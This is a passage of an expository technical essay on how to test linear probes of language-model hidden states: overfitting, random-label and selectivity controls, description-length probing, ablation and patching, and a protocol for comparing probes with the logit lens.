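w · h_i + b = y_i      for i = 1, ..., 2,128
```

where y_i is 1 if that letter is the label of question i and 0 otherwise. This gives 2,128 equations with 3,073 unknowns. If no vector is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible set of labels. A researcher could shuffle the answers at random and still obtain a probe with 100% accuracy on the training questions. In Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 entries, there is even more room. Venkatesh's counting experiment, with 13 prompts, is an extreme case.

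On new questions, a probe that had memorised shuffled answers would be right about 25% of the time. Wong and colleagues held out about 237 questions, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points when accuracy is near 25%. A probe at one layer must therefore score roughly 31% to be distinguishable from guessing. Choosing the best of Llama's 28 layers afterwards makes a high score more likely by chance. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer's probe would score about 31% on average even if none of the vectors encoded anything about the answer.

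Wong and colleagues also used regularisation, which penalises large weights:

```
training loss = prediction error + λ · (sum of squared weights)
```

The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit individual questions through small quirks in their vectors. They chose its strength by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and testing on the rest. For the probes that score each option separately, they chose the strongest penalty they had tried. This suggests that overfitting was a real danger and that an even stronger penalty might have worked better.

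These per-option probes use four vectors from each question, or about 8,512 in the training set, which is too many for a linear probe to fit every possible labelling. But vectors from the same question resemble each other, and training a probe on options A to C and testing it on option D would not test it on a new question. Wong and colleagues avoided this by putting all four vectors from a question in either the training set or the test set.

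### Random labels and selectivity

Held-out questions do not rule out every form of memorisation, because the same words recur in different questions. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can do by memorising words. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a language model older than most transformers. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences, so "hen" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

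They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives some of their results. The untrained network combines ELMo's word vectors using random weights.

| Probe | Vectors from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
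| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its score by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced the random-tag score to 80.6% and left the real score at 97.2%. Weight penalties and smaller training sets also helped. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not help consistently.

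Probe accuracy can be misleading when comparing layers. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they also predicted random tags much more accurately from the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which helps with tagging even if the layer represents parts of speech no better. A probe on an early layer of a language model could benefit in the same way. If this advantage shrinks with depth, as it did in ELMo, it can inflate early scores but cannot explain why probes for the correct option improve through the middle layers.

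Giving each science question a random answer would be a much weaker control. Each question occurs only once, so memorised answers would not help on the test questions, and any probe would score about 25%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control of this kind, with labels shuffled across whole sequences. On a parity task, which has two possible answers, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones were almost perfect. Such a control can reveal a leak between the training and test sets, but it does not measure what a probe could learn from recurring words.

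A more demanding control gives the same random label to all examples that share a feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position one random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful cue. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the colour-copying questions, a similar control could label "white" as always right and "grey" as always wrong, to test how well a probe learns arbitrary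 labels for words.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity because the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although memory is part of linguistic competence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests had suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the probe has to use information in the vectors that identifies the words. A high control score therefore shows only that a probe could have relied on memorised words on the real task.

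*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Without a probe, transmitting the 2,128 answers takes 4,256 bits, at 2 bits each. A probe that had memorised random answers would save nothing, because its description would have to contain them. Barez and colleagues describe this as a change from asking whether a probe can extract a property to asking how easily it can.

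### Cues in the words, the options and the letters

A researcher can measure how much of a probe's score comes from the words alone by training a second probe on the word vectors that enter the first layer. Pimentel and colleagues made this kind of comparison for parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. A probe with one fixed vector per word reduced it to 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT's vectors, which also depend on the rest of the sentence, reduced it to 0.23. BERT's vectors therefore provided only 0.16 bits more than the fixed vectors. In six of the languages, they gave no measurable advantage.

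A baseline probe on the word vector at the answer position will score 25% however informative the question's words are, because that vector always represents the same bracket. A fairer baseline averages the word vectors of the question and of each of the four options separately, then gives the probe all five averages. An untrained network with the same architecture is also useful, because it mixes the words together without having learned anything about them. Even the counting results need such a baseline, since averaging vectors can itself reveal the count.

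An options-only baseline removes the question and keeps the list of options. Nobody can tell from "dog, horse, hen, cow" which animal the missing question asks about. If a probe still beats the 25% expected from guessing on many such lists, it must be using patterns left by the question writers, such as a tendency to make the right option longer or more precise. Only the accuracy above this baseline depends on the question. Wong and colleagues compared their probes with guessing and did not examine known biases in option length or position, so such patterns may account for some of the per-option score.

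Transfer to another dataset is a partial substitute. Wong and colleagues' four-way and per-option probes both also worked on the colour questions. The habits of people who write school science questions can't easily explain that result. However, both datasets used the same prompt format, and the colour task has its own shortcut. The letter-permutation test addresses the separate problem of distinguishing an option's position from its letter.

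A probe could pass all of these tests and still perform part of the computation that the model has not yet done. Suppose the vector after the last of four options contains a separate score for how well each one fits the question. A four-way linear probe can match each score to a label and return the label with the highest score. The probe then identifies the best option, although the model has only scored the options and not yet compared them. This would fit Wong and colleagues' finding that editing the four-way signal at that point had almost no effect on the answer.

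Probes' poor performance in some layers is some evidence that they don't supply most of the answer themselves. If a linear probe could answer science questions from the words alone, it should do well as soon as the words are available. Yet the per-option probes did poorly in early layers, and in Wang and colleagues' study the probes for Llama and OLMo found almost nothing on logic questions at any layer. Where probe accuracy rises in later layers, part of the rise may come from attention bringing words to the position that the probe reads. But at the line break after an option, that option's text is only a few tokens away, so a long delay before accuracy rises there is more likely to reflect processing by the model. The probe probably supplies a small part of the answer in the middle layers of these models, but nobody has measured its contribution.

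### Decodable and used

Testing whether later layers use the answer requires intervening on the vector, even if the probe passes every control.

Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, removes the component that the probe reads:

```
h_new = h − (h · w / |w|²) · w
```

If the model answers worse after the activation's component along the probe's weight vector w is removed, that component contributed to its answers. Removing an equally large component along a random direction helps to rule out that any removal of that size would do the same damage. *Overthinking the Truth* mentions that setting a component to zero can also do damage by giving the later layers unfamiliar input if the component is far from zero on average, so replacing it with its average is safer.

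If the answers do not change, the result is harder to interpret, because the vector may still contain the answer. Suppose that its two entries are (s + n, n), where the signal s is 2 when A is correct and −2 when B is correct, and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first and is always right. Removing the direction (1, −1) gives

```
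(s + n, n)  →  (s/2 + n, s/2 + n)
```

The old probe now returns zero every time. A new probe trained on the changed vectors would still be right 84% of the time, and later layers could use the remaining signal too. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Repeatedly training a new probe and removing its direction eventually removes everything a linear probe can find.

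Patching in the component from a run where a different option is correct tests whether the signal is sufficient to change the answer. This test is more specific than removing the component, because damaging the model's computation would rarely be enough to make it choose that option's letter.

A layer's activations can influence the output even when probes fail to decode the answer from them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work by Nadaf (2026) on function vectors, which carry a task from one prompt to another. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output although the logit lens, a tuned lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer. The vectors may have specified only the task, with later layers computing the answer, so the steering is weak evidence that the answer was already encoded.

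### Steps between the lens and the probe

The lens and a probe differ in many ways. For example, the lens uses no labels, while a four-way probe on Llama-3.2-3B fits 12,292 parameters to them. Two intermediate classifiers help separate the reasons for the gap in their accuracy. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Classifier at one middle layer | Numbers fitted to labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
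| Logit lens, four letters | 0 | 26% |
| Logit lens with an offset for each letter | 4 | 38% |
| Linear classifier on the four lens logits | 20 | 45% |
| Linear probe on the whole vector | 12,292 | 85% |

In this example, a constant preference for some letters hides 12 points of accuracy. Another 7 points come from differences among the four letters' logits that their order does not reflect. The last 40 depend on directions that do not affect those logits. A mismatch with W_U could explain only this last part, which is also the most exposed to overfitting because it involves almost all the fitted parameters.

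The calibrated accuracy in *Overthinking the Truth* works like the second classifier, and with four labels its threshold is the 75th percentile instead of the median. Without this adjustment, the early-layer readings for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J were much noisier and sometimes no better than guessing. Fitting one number per label can therefore recover some of the information that the lens appears to miss in early layers.

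### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Apply the lens and the probe to the same normalised vector, at the same layer and token position. Analyse the line break after the options separately.
2. Limit both tools to the same four letters and use the same metric, such as accuracy. Score them against the correct answer and, with a second probe, against the model's own choice.
3. Keep all vectors from a question on one side of the split. Fit the offsets and the probe on the training questions, test everything on the same held-out questions, and repeat with several random splits.
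4. Include the lens with fitted offsets and the classifier on its four logits as intermediate steps.
5. At every layer, run the word-vector, untrained-network and options-only baselines, a random-label control tied to recurring words, and a test with permuted letters. Then try the trained probe on a second dataset.
6. Plot the full curves and date each rise by the same rule. *Overthinking the Truth*, for instance, dates a divergence between two curves to the layer where it first reaches half its final size.
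7. Patch the component that the probe reads, with random directions as a control, before concluding that the model uses it.
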